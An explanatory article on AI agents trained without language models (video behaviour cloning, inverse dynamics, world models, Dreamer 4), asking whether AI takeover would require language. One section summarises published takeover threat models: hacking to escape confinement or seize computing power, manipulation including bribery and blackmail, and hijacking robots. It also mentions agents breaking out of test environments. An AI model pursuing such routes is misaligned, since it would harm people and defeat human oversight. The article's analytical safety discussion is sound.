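# AI agents built without language models, and whether takeover would require language

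## What an agent without a language model is

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions that may change them. A chess program is an agent whose surroundings are the board. Self-driving cars are also agents, as are programs that book flights by moving a cursor around a website. Developers build today's most capable general-purpose agents on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text before they are trained to act. There are other ways to build agents, some older than language models, and several well-funded companies expect one of them to become the leading approach. This raises the AI safety question of whether an AI that never learned from text could take power from people, or whether taking power depends on language.

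An agent's policy is the part that maps what it observes to its next action. Researchers write it as π(a | o), the probability of choosing action a after observation o. In a modern agent, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to improve the agent's actions, by a measure that someone has to define.

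In reinforcement learning, "better" means more reward, a number the agent receives after it acts. The agent tries actions, usually in a game or a simulator, without being shown the right one, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding the field, described the setting to Patel in a 2025 podcast interview (*Richard Sutton*) as a stream of sensation, action and reward that continues for the agent's whole life.

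### From predicting text to acting

A language model starts out differently, with a stage called pretraining. Its developers feed it an enormous amount of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and at each point they adjust the weights so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. At first this mostly meant people rewarding the answers they liked, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Developers now also put models into practice environments full of tasks with checkable answers, such as coding problems and proofs. A program marks each attempt, and the mark determines the reward. Much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use came from this training.

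Developers turn such a model into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software that finds commands in its output, runs them, and feeds the results back in. The language model is then the policy. Its observation is everything in its context, often including screenshots, and its action is the next stretch of text.

The leading agents are already trained with a good deal of reinforcement learning, so their starting point is what distinguishes them. Transformer points out that most of what these models know still comes from pretraining, and that the later reinforcement learning mainly refines how they use it. A language-model agent is therefore one whose core network first learned to predict text, even if it also takes in images. Many robots qualify, because their makers took a model that already read text and pictures and trained it further to move an arm. A non-language-model agent is one whose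 core network did not start from a text-trained model.

A network can have the same basic design as a language model without being one. Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer, which can learn from any kind of sequence. In 2022, researchers took a small network with the same basic design as ChatGPT and trained it only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never showed it the board or the rules, but its internal activity came to represent the board.

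### Four places where language can enter

An agent can depend on language in its training data, the goals people give it, its reasoning, or its outputs. It can depend on language in some of these and not in others.

Training data is the most obvious way for language to get into an agent, and it is hard to keep language out of it. A developer who trains only on video, with no books or web pages, will still include speech on the soundtrack, street signs, and menus on recorded screens. Goals are easier to keep free of language. A person can type "put the cup on the shelf", but can also give the agent a picture of the cup on the shelf or a score to maximise. A typed goal usually requires an extra network that reads text, which adds some language training to the system.

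Agents vary in how they reason and what they output. Current language models often write out intermediate steps in words before they act. A chess engine searches through possible moves, and some other agents simulate possible futures in a numerical code that no person can read. Outputs range from emails and computer code to the turning force in a robot's joints. Keystrokes fall in between, because a series of them may or may not spell a word.

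An agent is "language-free" if it has no language at any of these four points, which is a much stricter condition than "non-language-model". FDM-1, a model from the company Standard Intelligence that learned to operate a computer from screen recordings, is a non-language-model agent, but it isn't language-free because the screens it learned from are full of words. AlphaZero, which David Silver's team at DeepMind built in 2017, is language-free. It beat Stockfish, then the standard chess engine. It learned only from games against itself, its goal was to win, it reasoned by searching through moves, and it produced only moves.

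Most clear examples of the strict case, such as AlphaZero, come from games or the control of simple movements. An agent running on an ordinary computer will encounter text within seconds. The strict case is therefore a useful extreme for thinking about what language contributes, but it poorly describes what most companies working on other routes are trying to build.

### Who is betting on another route

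Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, left Meta to found AMI Labs. He thinks large language models are a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). Investors gave the company $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In its founding statement, AMI Labs claims that real intelligence starts in the world, not in language. It concedes that learning to predict the next piece of data has worked astonishingly well for text, but the same approach does badly with much of what a camera records, because details such as the movement of each leaf on a windblown tree are unpredictable. The company instead trains world models, networks that predict what will follow from an action, and has them predict an abstract summary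 of the scene that omits such details.

LeCun also points to driving. 凤凰网's Chinese-language news report *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) quotes him as saying in Seoul in October that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere. This is weaker evidence against language models than it looks, because it shows that machines learn inefficiently whatever they learn from. Waymo's cars learn directly from driving, and Transformer puts their experience at more than 200 million miles on real roads plus billions in simulation, which is hundreds of human lifetimes, but they have not matched the teenager either.

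David Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which relies on reinforcement learning alone. Fortune (2026) described him as having a reputation for dogmatism on the subject and as holding that no other method could produce an AI that surpasses human knowledge. The company raised over $1 billion in April 2026 but has no product yet. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investors Huang and Lin, describes a planned "superlearner" that gets no pretraining and no human examples to imitate, and learns everything from the consequences of its own actions. AlphaZero is the best argument for the plan, but chess has exact rules and an undisputed winner, which most of the world lacks.

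Sutton, who once taught Silver, has also started a company, Oak Lab in Toronto, with a former student, Khurram Javed. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". Sutton complains that language models learn what a person would say, when an agent needs to learn what will happen. Sutton also objects that they stop learning once they are in use, because their weights stay fixed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia, Sutton said that an agent must keep learning because the world is far bigger than any mind. Sutton's estimate of how much language contributes to intelligence has risen a little. In the 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton called language "just a small veneer" on an intelligence that humans share with squirrels. By 2026,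 Sutton was describing the fluent use of language as "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

Other companies train on video of people doing things. General Intuition uses clips of people playing video games, and Standard Intelligence uses recordings of people working at computers. Their reasoning is simpler than LeCun's or Sutton's. People rarely write down each movement of the hand or the mouse, so text is a poor record of action, but there is a huge amount of video showing what people do.

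The view opposed to all of these is that scaled-up language models will reach the goal first, usually meaning artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Patel put the main argument for this view to Sutton, which is that a model that has imitated people already gets some answers right, so reinforcement learning has something to reward, whereas an agent starting from nothing may go a very long time without success. Sutton agreed that an agent could in principle start from human knowledge, but replied that in practice researchers get locked into that approach and lose to methods that scale better. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel still expected language models to reach AGI first, but added that the successors those models build will "almost certainly" follow Sutton's vision.

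The current state of the alternatives supports Patel's view on the order of arrival. Oliver Cameron runs Odyssey, a world-model company, so he has an incentive to promote the technology. Yet he told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", comparing them to a language model from 2019.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, takes a position between the camps. He gives roughly even odds that "one or two big ideas" are still missing, and told Big Technology that the known techniques also have plenty of room to improve. He nonetheless expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). A missing idea could be a way for a language model to keep learning while in use, which would leave its text-trained core in place, so the even odds should not be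 read as the odds between language models and their rivals.

Another technology could still replace whichever one reaches AGI first. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026), another DeepMind researcher, lists a shift in the underlying technology as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, along with scaling, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself. If Patel and Genewein are right, agents without a language model could matter most as a second generation, designed partly by language models. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, doubts that language models will come up with such a new paradigm any time soon.

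### What taking power would require

Takeover capability is the ability of an AI system, or of many copies of it, to gain and keep power against human resistance, whether or not it would ever try. LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents of AI agents breaking into outside systems came from "leaky and horribly designed" test environments. Someone who agrees with him could still want to know which abilities would make an agent dangerous if it got out of its test environment.

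Three published accounts broadly agree on what could enable an AI to take over. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six skills that would give an AI a strategic advantage: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, and economically productive work. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) names a similar set, including scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and military and political strategy. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) puts more emphasis on the number of AIs than on their intelligence. It estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies would be a threat even if none were cleverer than a capable person.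 Karnofsky answered the objection that software has no body by arguing that AIs could recruit or pay people, operate machines remotely, and design robots.

The tasks in these accounts fall into four groups: research and software work, computer intrusion, influence over people, and physical force. Research and software work includes Bostrom's self-improvement and technology research, along with most of the productive work that would bring in money. Computer intrusion would let an AI escape confinement or seize more computing power. Influence over people ranges from honest persuasion to bribery and blackmail. Bostrom doesn't list physical force separately, because in his account an AI gets it through the other skills, for instance by hijacking military robots. It has its own group here because an AI would somehow have to overcome people who resist a takeover.

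All four groups would need strategy, so it does not belong to any one of them. Carlsmith calls the crucial part "strategic awareness", meaning that the agent plans with a model of the world that represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. AlphaZero plans very well but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only a chessboard. An agent with strategic awareness would have to know something about governments, companies, data centres and the people who can switch it off, and most of that knowledge is recorded in words.

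Whether takeover would require language is therefore two questions: whether an agent must start from text, and whether it must end up understanding language, however it started. The answers can differ. Children learn to talk years before they can read, and Silver's superlearner, if it worked as planned, would start with no text and rediscover language. If an agent doesn't need to start from text, a laboratory that never trained a language model could produce a dangerous one. The second question is harder, and people disagree about it. David Jilk has argued that an AI capable of a runaway intelligence explosion would need a faculty for concepts and language much like the human one. Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel's mind would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence, and he admires how squirrels get past any obstacle to reach a bird feeder, though that is far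 short of takeover.

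## Learning to act from video

The internet holds millions of hours of video of people playing games and using computers, but very little of it records what their hands were doing. A video of someone editing a film shows clips sliding along a timeline, but not which keys the editor pressed or when they clicked the mouse. OpenAI described this obstacle in 2022, when it released an agent that had learned to play Minecraft from online videos. Language models don't face it, because their action is to produce the next word, and the text they learn from already contains that word.

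The gap matters because most video-trained agents learn by behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. At each moment t of a recording, the policy receives the frames so far, o₁ to oₜ, and assigns a probability to every possible action. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), where aₜ is the action the person took. Each term is zero if the policy gave that action a probability of 1, and grows as the probability falls. Language models are trained with the same formula, with tokens in place of actions. Behaviour cloning requires no reward or trial and error, but training can't begin until the developer knows aₜ.

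### Four ways to recover the actions

The most direct way to record people's actions is to log their inputs while they play or work, but paying contractors to do this gets expensive. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) estimated that logging as much play as they had on video would have cost millions of dollars.

General Intuition has a cheaper supply of training video. Its sister company, Medal, runs an app on which more than 17 million people a month capture and share clips of their games, and the clips come with a record of the player's actions. Medal has billions of these clips, according to GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*. Pim de Witte, who runs General Intuition, told GamesBeat that the company's models predict the actions people take, not the pixels they see, and that they transferred to real robots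 much faster than expected. The article gives no measurements, and the model was not yet on general release, so the robot claim rests on de Witte's word.

Some players add an overlay to their videos showing a game controller whose buttons light up as they press them. The habit began among speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible. A developer can train a network to read the overlay and recover something close to the real inputs without having to record them. This works only for games that people play with a controller, and only with videos from players who use the overlay.

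An inverse dynamics model is a network that watches ordinary video and infers which action a person took from the frames before and after the action. For example, if a "K" appears in a document, the person probably pressed the K key. The model estimates p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T), the probability of an action at time t given every frame in the recording. This is far easier to learn than a policy, because working out what a person has just done depends mostly on how the game or the computer works, while predicting what they are about to do depends on what they want. A developer can therefore log people's actions for a fairly small number of hours, train the inverse dynamics model on those recordings, and use it to label the remaining video.

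Latent-action methods can learn from video that doesn't record which keys the person pressed. One network compresses the change between two successive frames into a short code. Another network predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. The code is too short to hold the whole picture, so training pushes it to hold the change. A policy can then learn to predict codes from unlabelled video, and a small set of labelled recordings is enough to translate the codes into key presses or motor commands.

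This method suits robotics because a video of a human hand contains no motor commands to recover. *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports that most robotics papers on unlabelled video use it. Its weakness is that nothing ties the code to the person's own actions, so the code can also reflect other changes in the picture, such as a passing car. Yue and colleagues inferred real key presses for their own game-playing agent because that was simpler and scaled well, and they left a direct comparison of the two methods to future work.

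### Video PreTraining

Faraz Torabi, Garrett Warnell and Peter Stone had already combined an inverse dynamics model with behaviour cloning in 2018. The inverse dynamics model learned from the agent's own attempts, so poor exploration produced poor training data. VPT instead used recordings of human contractors, who reach most of the relevant situations by playing normally, and applied the method on a much larger scale.

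Minecraft players start in a randomly generated landscape, where they gather materials and make tools in a fixed order, with each tool giving access to the next material. VPT's agent plays as a person does, at 20 frames per second with a mouse and keyboard, and has to drag items around menus to make anything. Trial and error alone would almost never work here, because cutting one log from a tree takes 60 consecutive frames of attacking it. A policy with a 50% chance of attacking on each frame would manage that about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

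Baker and colleagues found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and filtered out segments with logos, webcam pictures or the wrong game mode, which left about 70,000 hours. They recorded 1,962 hours of contractors' play to train the inverse dynamics model. On recordings it had not trained on, the model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. The method needed less contractor data than this. When they repeated the labelling with models trained on fewer hours of play, policies trained on the resulting labels crafted nothing if the model had learned from under 10 hours, and improved little once it had learned from 100. They estimated that enough contractor data would cost about $2,000.

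They then trained a policy with half a billion weights on the 70,000 labelled hours, which took nine days on 720 graphics processors. It learned to fell trees, saw the logs into planks, and turn the planks into a crafting table, which players need for most of the rest of the game. It also swam, hunted and raided villages. But it was slow, averaging one crafting table in about five hours, while contractors made one about every 11 minutes. Further behaviour cloning on recordings of contractors building houses raised its output of crafting tables 213-fold, and it began making stone tools.

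Reinforcement learning produced the largest gains. The researchers gave the agent ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20, and rewarded it for each item along the way. An agent that started from random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. The agent pretrained on video, then trained further to imitate early-game footage, made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of attempts, found diamonds in almost 20%, and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players given the same goal and time limit did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of attempts, respectively. The agent practised for about 1.3 million episodes, or roughly 25 years of continuous play.

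The agent also had to avoid forgetting what it had learned from video. Many of those skills, such as using a furnace, were useless until it had mastered earlier steps, and by then reinforcement learning could have erased them. The researchers therefore added a penalty for drifting too far from the video-trained policy. Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes.

These results support Patel's argument that reinforcement learning needs to start from human imitation. But VPT learned to imitate humans from video rather than text, so the argument doesn't necessarily favour starting from a language model. DeepMind's Dreamer 4 later got further than VPT's imitation-only agents by practising inside a learned simulation of the game.

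### FDM-1

Standard Intelligence applied the same method to ordinary computer work with FDM-1, which it introduced in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*. TBPN Digest covered FDM-1 in *Standard Intelligence trains computer-use models on 30fps screen capture* (February 2026). Developers usually built computer-use agents by taking a model that already read text and images, training it further on screenshots that contractors had annotated, and finishing with reinforcement learning on particular tasks. Annotation is expensive, and the largest open dataset of computer actions contained less than 20 hours of video.

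The company trained FDM-1 in three stages. It first trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings labelled by contractors. That model then labelled 11 million hours of video. Finally, the company trained the policy on part of that video, but it hasn't said how much. It calls the policy a "forward dynamics model", which is confusing because FDM-1 predicts the next action, while the term elsewhere means a network that predicts the next observation.

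Computer use is harder to label than Minecraft because some actions have no visible effect until later. When someone presses Cmd+C to copy a sentence, the screen usually doesn't change. The sentence may not be pasted until minutes later, so the labeller needs to see later frames. Standard Intelligence used masked diffusion. The inverse dynamics model receives a stretch of video with a blank beside each frame for the action, and estimates all the blanks at once. It fills in the ones it is most confident about, uses those to estimate the rest again, and repeats until no blanks remain. This way, an easy keystroke can help to settle an ambiguous one. A simpler labeller that also used later frames constantly made typos, probably because it picked each key independently of its picks for the surrounding keys.

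The policy can press and release keys, scroll, and move the mouse. Keys are easy to turn into tokens because there are a limited number of them. Mouse movements are harder because, on a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen, the cursor could in principle make more than eight million different jumps between frames. Standard Intelligence splits each jump into a horizontal and a vertical part, divides each by the size of the screen, and puts it in one of 49 bins. The bins widen exponentially, so small movements are recorded more precisely than large ones. This leaves 49 × 49 = 2,401 combinations. The policy also predicts where the next click will land, which keeps the cursor on a sensible path.

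Long tasks also require a long memory, and video fills memory quickly. VPT could look back only six seconds. FDM-1's video encoder, which turns frames into tokens, fits 100 minutes of video into 1 million tokens. At 30 frames per second, that is 180,000 frames, or about 5.6 tokens per frame on average. The company says existing vision-language models use a million tokens for a single minute, or about 556 per frame. Screen recordings are hard to compress because the amount of information on a screen varies widely, from almost none on a blank desktop to a lot on a page of small print. The company trained the encoder to compress video without any labels, and tested whether it kept enough detail partly by having it transcribe text.

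Standard Intelligence tested the policy on thousands of simulated desktops, with 5,000 attempts per task at each stage of training. It compared training on the contractors' labelled recordings with training on video labelled by the inverse dynamics model. The automatically labelled video gave better results for hitting targets with the mouse, remembering symbols, and operating menus and buttons. On typing and verbal tasks, the policy kept improving with more of this video, but more slowly than on the contractors' data. The company attributes the slower improvement to noise in the labels, which is plausible because a cursor that lands two pixels off still hits the button, while one wrong letter spoils a word. These comparisons show that the labelling works, but they are all between versions of the company's own model, so they don't show how FDM-1 would compare with a language-model agent on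 the same job.

The driving test is the most surprising result. The company connected FDM-1 to a car through a web page that let it steer with the arrow keys, and tuned it on less than an hour of driving data. The model then drove the car around a block in San Francisco. On recorded driving, it began with 50% accuracy at predicting whether the driver would press left, right or nothing, and it improved faster than a version that had the video encoder but no training on computer use. The starting accuracy is modest, since always guessing the most common of the three answers would score at least a third. The faster improvement is more informative, because it suggests that learning to operate computers taught the model something about steering in general, though the drive around the block was a very short test.

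In another demonstration, FDM-1 found a bug in a mock banking app by trying to reach as many different states of the program as it could. Security researchers explore programs in a similar way to find weaknesses, so this ability is relevant to computer intrusion, but a single demonstration is little evidence of how often it would work.

Standard Intelligence trained FDM-1 "with no language model transfer", which makes it a non-language-model agent, and it doesn't write out its reasoning before it acts. But its training also included transcripts, to give it a general grounding in language and prepare it to follow instructions later, so it is harder to classify than its design suggests. The company counts about 1.25 trillion transcript tokens, about four times the roughly 300 billion tokens OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its largest language model of 2020. Spread over 11 million hours of video,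 the transcripts would average almost 1,900 tokens per minute. People speak at roughly a tenth of that rate, so the transcripts probably include a lot of on-screen text as well as speech.

FDM-1 is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn to use a computer without starting from a language model, but very weak evidence that it can do so without language. Training the same model with the transcripts removed would help test this, but the company reports no such comparison.

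Standard Intelligence's *A Brief Fundraising Update* says the company, then a team of six, raised $75 million to scale up the approach. The company expects later models to be superhuman at general computer tasks, as language models already are at coding. It also thinks current alignment techniques could not safely steer a model that learned as well as a person, and plans to study small versions of that problem.

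### Agents for many games

VPT played a single game. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on more than 1,000 games, using videos that included an on-screen picture of the player's controller. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of video from 818 creators. Software located the controller picture by matching it against about 300 templates, and a network then read the buttons and joysticks. The network got the buttons right in 96% of frames, and its joystick readings accounted for 84% of the variation in the true positions. Training on everything had produced a policy that too often did nothing, so the researchers discarded stretches in which the player did little, which left 40,000 hours. They also blacked out the controller picture in the training video so that the policy could not read the player's actions from it.

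NitroGen produces actions 16 at a time by flow matching, a technique from image generation. During training, the developers blend a real sequence of 16 actions, a, with random noise, ε, to get (1 − s)ε + s·a, where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real sequence). The network receives the blend and the current frame, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the real actions. When it plays, it starts with noise and moves in the direction it predicts, in 16 small steps, to reach a usable sequence.

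Magne and colleagues adapted NitroGen's design from a robot controller that accepted typed instructions, removing the part that read them. NitroGen therefore takes in no language and produces none. But other researchers had trained its image encoder, SigLIP 2, on pictures together with text. What NitroGen picks out in a scene thus depends partly on how people describe pictures, so the agent is not clearly language-free.

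Without any tuning, NitroGen completed some tasks in games of very different kinds, and did about as well in randomly generated levels as in fixed ones it might have memorised. To measure the benefit of the broad training, the researchers left one game out, then tuned NitroGen on that game and compared it with a network of the same design trained on it alone. With 30 hours of data from an action role-playing game, NitroGen's success rate was 52% higher in combat and 25% higher in navigation. These are relative gains, so 52% could mean a rise from 40 successes in 100 to about 61. The gain was only 5% for tasks peculiar to the game, so the broad training helped mainly with skills that action games share, such as dodging and finding a path.

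NitroGen reacts to a single frame at a time, because giving it more frames brought no benefit, and it can't plan far ahead. The testing software also paused the game while the network computed its next move, which wouldn't be possible for a robot or against a live opponent.

The main constraint on Pixels2Play, an open model from the company Player2, was that it had to play in real time. The 2025 version played simple games at about the level of a human novice. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version trained on more than 8,300 hours of logged play by experienced players, across about 40 games. It runs at 20 frames per second on a high-end consumer graphics card. To reach that speed, the researchers trained a small network from scratch instead of adapting a vision-language model. The network represents each frame with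 a single token and uses the last 200 steps, or ten seconds, as context. It produces one compressed action, which a smaller network expands into as many as four key presses plus the mouse. This is about five times faster than having the main network produce every part.

Pixels2Play can take goals as text instructions. A commercial vision-language model generated these from the recordings, describing what the player might have been trying to do, such as "move toward the skull gate". A frozen text encoder turns the instructions into numbers for the policy. Most frames have no instruction, and the model can play without any. Like FDM-1's policy, this one didn't start from a model trained on text, but unlike FDM-1, Pixels2Play used a language model to help prepare its training data.

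The researchers call their best model competitive with human players, but their scored tests compare four sizes of the model with each other. The largest, with 1.2 billion weights, averaged 36.8 seconds per lap of a hovercraft course, and the smallest averaged 41.1. Human judges who didn't know which model had made each video also preferred the larger models. The researchers limit their claim of good play to simple games that don't need complex planning.

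They also measured how the error falls as the data grows. For the largest model, the test loss fits L(D) = 1.111 + (17/D)^0.2336, where D is the number of training frames. More data won't lower the loss below 1.111, since people faced with the same screen don't always do the same thing. Each doubling of the data cuts the rest of the loss by only about 15%, so halving it takes about 19 times as much data. At that rate, paying more people to play soon becomes impractical, which is why inferred labels are attractive.

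But inferred labels worked less well here than in VPT. The researchers trained a version on about ten times as much online video, using an inverse dynamics model to fill in the actions, and then on all the logged play. It predicted human actions better than a version trained on logged play alone, but human judges didn't prefer its play, and its scores in the simple test games hardly changed. The researchers suspect that it learned odd movements from video of unrelated games. In VPT, all the video came from the game the agent would play. If they're right, a corpus as varied as FDM-1's helps only when the model is large enough, or tuned well enough, to avoid carrying habits from one setting into another.

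### Where copying goes wrong

A policy trained by behaviour cloning can have a low prediction error and still play badly, for two well-known reasons. One is causal confusion, in which the policy predicts the right action for the wrong reason. The standard example is a driving policy that can see the car's brake light. In the recordings, the light is on whenever the driver is braking, so the policy may learn to brake when the light is on. A policy that has learned this rule never brakes on the road, because the light stays off until it does.

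In games, the player's previous action usually causes this problem. Suppose a player holds each key for one second. At 20 frames per second, the action changes once in 20 frames, so a policy that ignores the screen and repeats the previous action will be right 95% of the time. It would score very well on recordings, but in a live game that starts with no key pressed, it would never move. Yue and colleagues had this problem with the 2025 version of Pixels2Play, which scored well on recordings but played badly until they removed past actions from its input. Removing them had a small drawback. In a racing game, a player may shift into gear at any point in the countdown, and a policy that can't tell whether it has already shifted has trouble choosing when to do so.

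For the 2026 version, Yue and colleagues restored the past actions and tested whether larger models would perform well with them. They began with a toy version of the brake-light problem, in which a network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on a moment ago, and random noise. They scored each network by log p(brake | obstacle, no light) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light), which is high if the network brakes for obstacles and not for the light. A network with no hidden layers can represent the correct rule, but training one made no progress towards it. Networks with more layers learned the rule, and deeper ones learned it faster.

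The full game-playing models can't be tested as cleanly, so the researchers swapped about half of the frames in a recording for frames from other scenes in the same game, left the action history alone, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions of a model that merely repeats old actions would barely change. The predictions changed more in larger models and in models with more training data, except when data was very scarce. This is good evidence that scale makes models less prone to repeating old actions, but weaker evidence of causal reasoning in general. The test measures whether a model uses the picture, not whether it uses the right part of it, so a policy that braked when it saw a brake light would score well.

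The other failure is compounding error. A policy learns from situations its demonstrators got into, and they were mostly competent, so one mistake can put the agent somewhere none of them had been, such as wedged in a corner facing a wall. Its next action there is more likely to be wrong too.

The number of steps spoiled by a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations, and in the worst case never recovers. In a task of T steps, a mistake at the first step spoils all T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε, or εT(T + 1)/2. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general bound of this kind in 2010. If the loss at each step is at most 1, a cloned policy's total loss exceeds that of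 the person it copies by at most εT².

Suppose a policy acts 20 times a second, errs once in 100,000 steps, and loses every step after a mistake because it can't recover. In a one-minute task of 1,200 steps, it loses about 7 steps on average, or a third of a second. In a ten-minute task of 12,000 steps, it loses about 720, or 36 seconds, so a task ten times longer leads to a loss a hundred times larger. If the policy could always recover within 20 steps, the average loss in the ten-minute task would be at most 2.4 steps. At FDM-1's 30 frames per second, an eight-hour working day has 864,000 steps, so even a policy this accurate would make eight or nine mistakes on average, and whether it could do a day's work would depend on how well it recovered from them.

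The bound is a worst case, and agents can learn to recover if their training data shows them how. For Pixels2Play, people watched the agent play, took over when it got stuck, and steered it back. The researchers added these corrections to the training data, where they made up less than 1% of the total. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because the agent practises in situations that its own mistakes create, as VPT's did for its 25 years of play. The need for recoveries is also a reason to worry about training on highlights. GamesBeat asked de Witte whether Medal's data suffers because players upload their victories and not their worst matches. De Witte called the objection shallow and said the company has access to other data too, but a collection of victories probably contains few examples of players getting out of trouble.

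Copying also doesn't give an agent a goal of its own. VPT's video-trained policy did whatever Minecraft players tend to do next, and nobody could ask it for a particular item. When Baker and colleagues fed a version of it captions from the videos, they could steer it only weakly. Pixels2Play had the same problem in a maze from the shooting game Quake, where the player must press three red buttons to open a door. Without instructions, the model often missed a button, since walking past one looks almost the same, frame by frame, as what an expert does. Adding the instruction "press the red button" made models of every size much more likely to succeed, though the researchers ran only five attempts per condition and the model follows only simple instructions like those in its training data. A goal doesn't have to be a sentence, however, and Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model*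 (2026) describes a video-trained agent that pursues goals it has never trained on.

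## Learning to predict the world and act on the predictions

An agent that only copies people cannot judge an action that nobody demonstrated. A world model gives the agent a way to judge such actions. It takes the agent's observations so far and a possible action, and predicts the next observation. In symbols, it estimates p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, aₜ). Developers can feed the prediction back into the model as though it were a real observation, along with another possible action, to predict two or more steps ahead. The agent can then compare sequences of actions before choosing one.

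Some world models predict every pixel of the next frame, while others predict a compressed code or a list of abstract features that a person couldn't view as an image. Many also predict reward.

A world model is useful only if its predictions depend on the proposed action, and training on ordinary recordings doesn't guarantee this. As *AnyGoal* (2026) describes, people's actions usually follow from their situation, so a model can often predict the next frame from the situation alone. If every driver in the recordings brakes at red lights, the model can learn that cars slow down at red lights and ignore the brake pedal. It then learns an average over the actions people took, ∫ p(o′ | o, a) π(a | o) da, instead of the prediction for a specific action, p(o′ | o, a). Such a model would predict that the car stops even when the agent proposes to accelerate. To prevent this, the training data needs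 to show different actions, including bad ones, in similar situations.

Developers have three main ways to turn a world model into an agent. They can train a policy inside the model, use the model to search for a good plan each time the agent acts, or build a robot controller that produces predictions and actions together.

### Practising inside a learned simulation

Imagination training is reinforcement learning on sequences that a world model generates. It especially suits robots, because a half-trained robot that learns by trial and error in a real kitchen will break things. The best-known examples are the Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner has developed over several generations. Dreamer 3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 1,400 hours of its own play, without human recordings. It played an easier version of the game, though, in which it received a list of the items it was carrying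 and could craft an item with a single command.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) removed these aids and trained their agent, Dreamer 4, only on recordings of Minecraft. It first played the real game when they tested it. They trained it in three phases.

In the first phase, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI's contractors had recorded for VPT. One network compresses each frame from nearly 700,000 numbers to about 8,000. Another predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions. It starts with random noise and refines it in four steps, while typical generators of this kind need 64 or more. Dreamer 4 needs fewer because the network also trains on large steps, learning to make each one produce the same result as two smaller ones. The model generates 21 frames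 per second on a single graphics processor, slightly faster than the game runs.

In the second phase, the developers add a policy and a reward predictor to the same network. Both receive a code for one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore or crafting a furnace. The policy learns by behaviour cloning from stretches of play in which someone completed the task, and the reward predictor learns to recognise when the task is complete. The policy can use the world model's internal activity, but the developers withhold the task from the world model, which might otherwise learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find diamonds, and predict success whatever the policy did.

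Practice happens in the third phase. The world model starts from a moment in a recording, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next frame, and the reward predictor scores it. The loop then continues from the predicted frame. Because these imagined sequences are much shorter than a game, the agent also learns a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. The value function learns to predict a quantity called the return:

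Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward at step t, vₜ is the value function's estimate, and cₜ is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise. The return is the current reward plus a discounted forecast of later rewards. This forecast is a weighted average of the value function's estimate and the return calculated from the next imagined step, with the weights set by λ, a number between 0 and 1. The last imagined step has no next step to calculate from, so its return is the value function's estimate.

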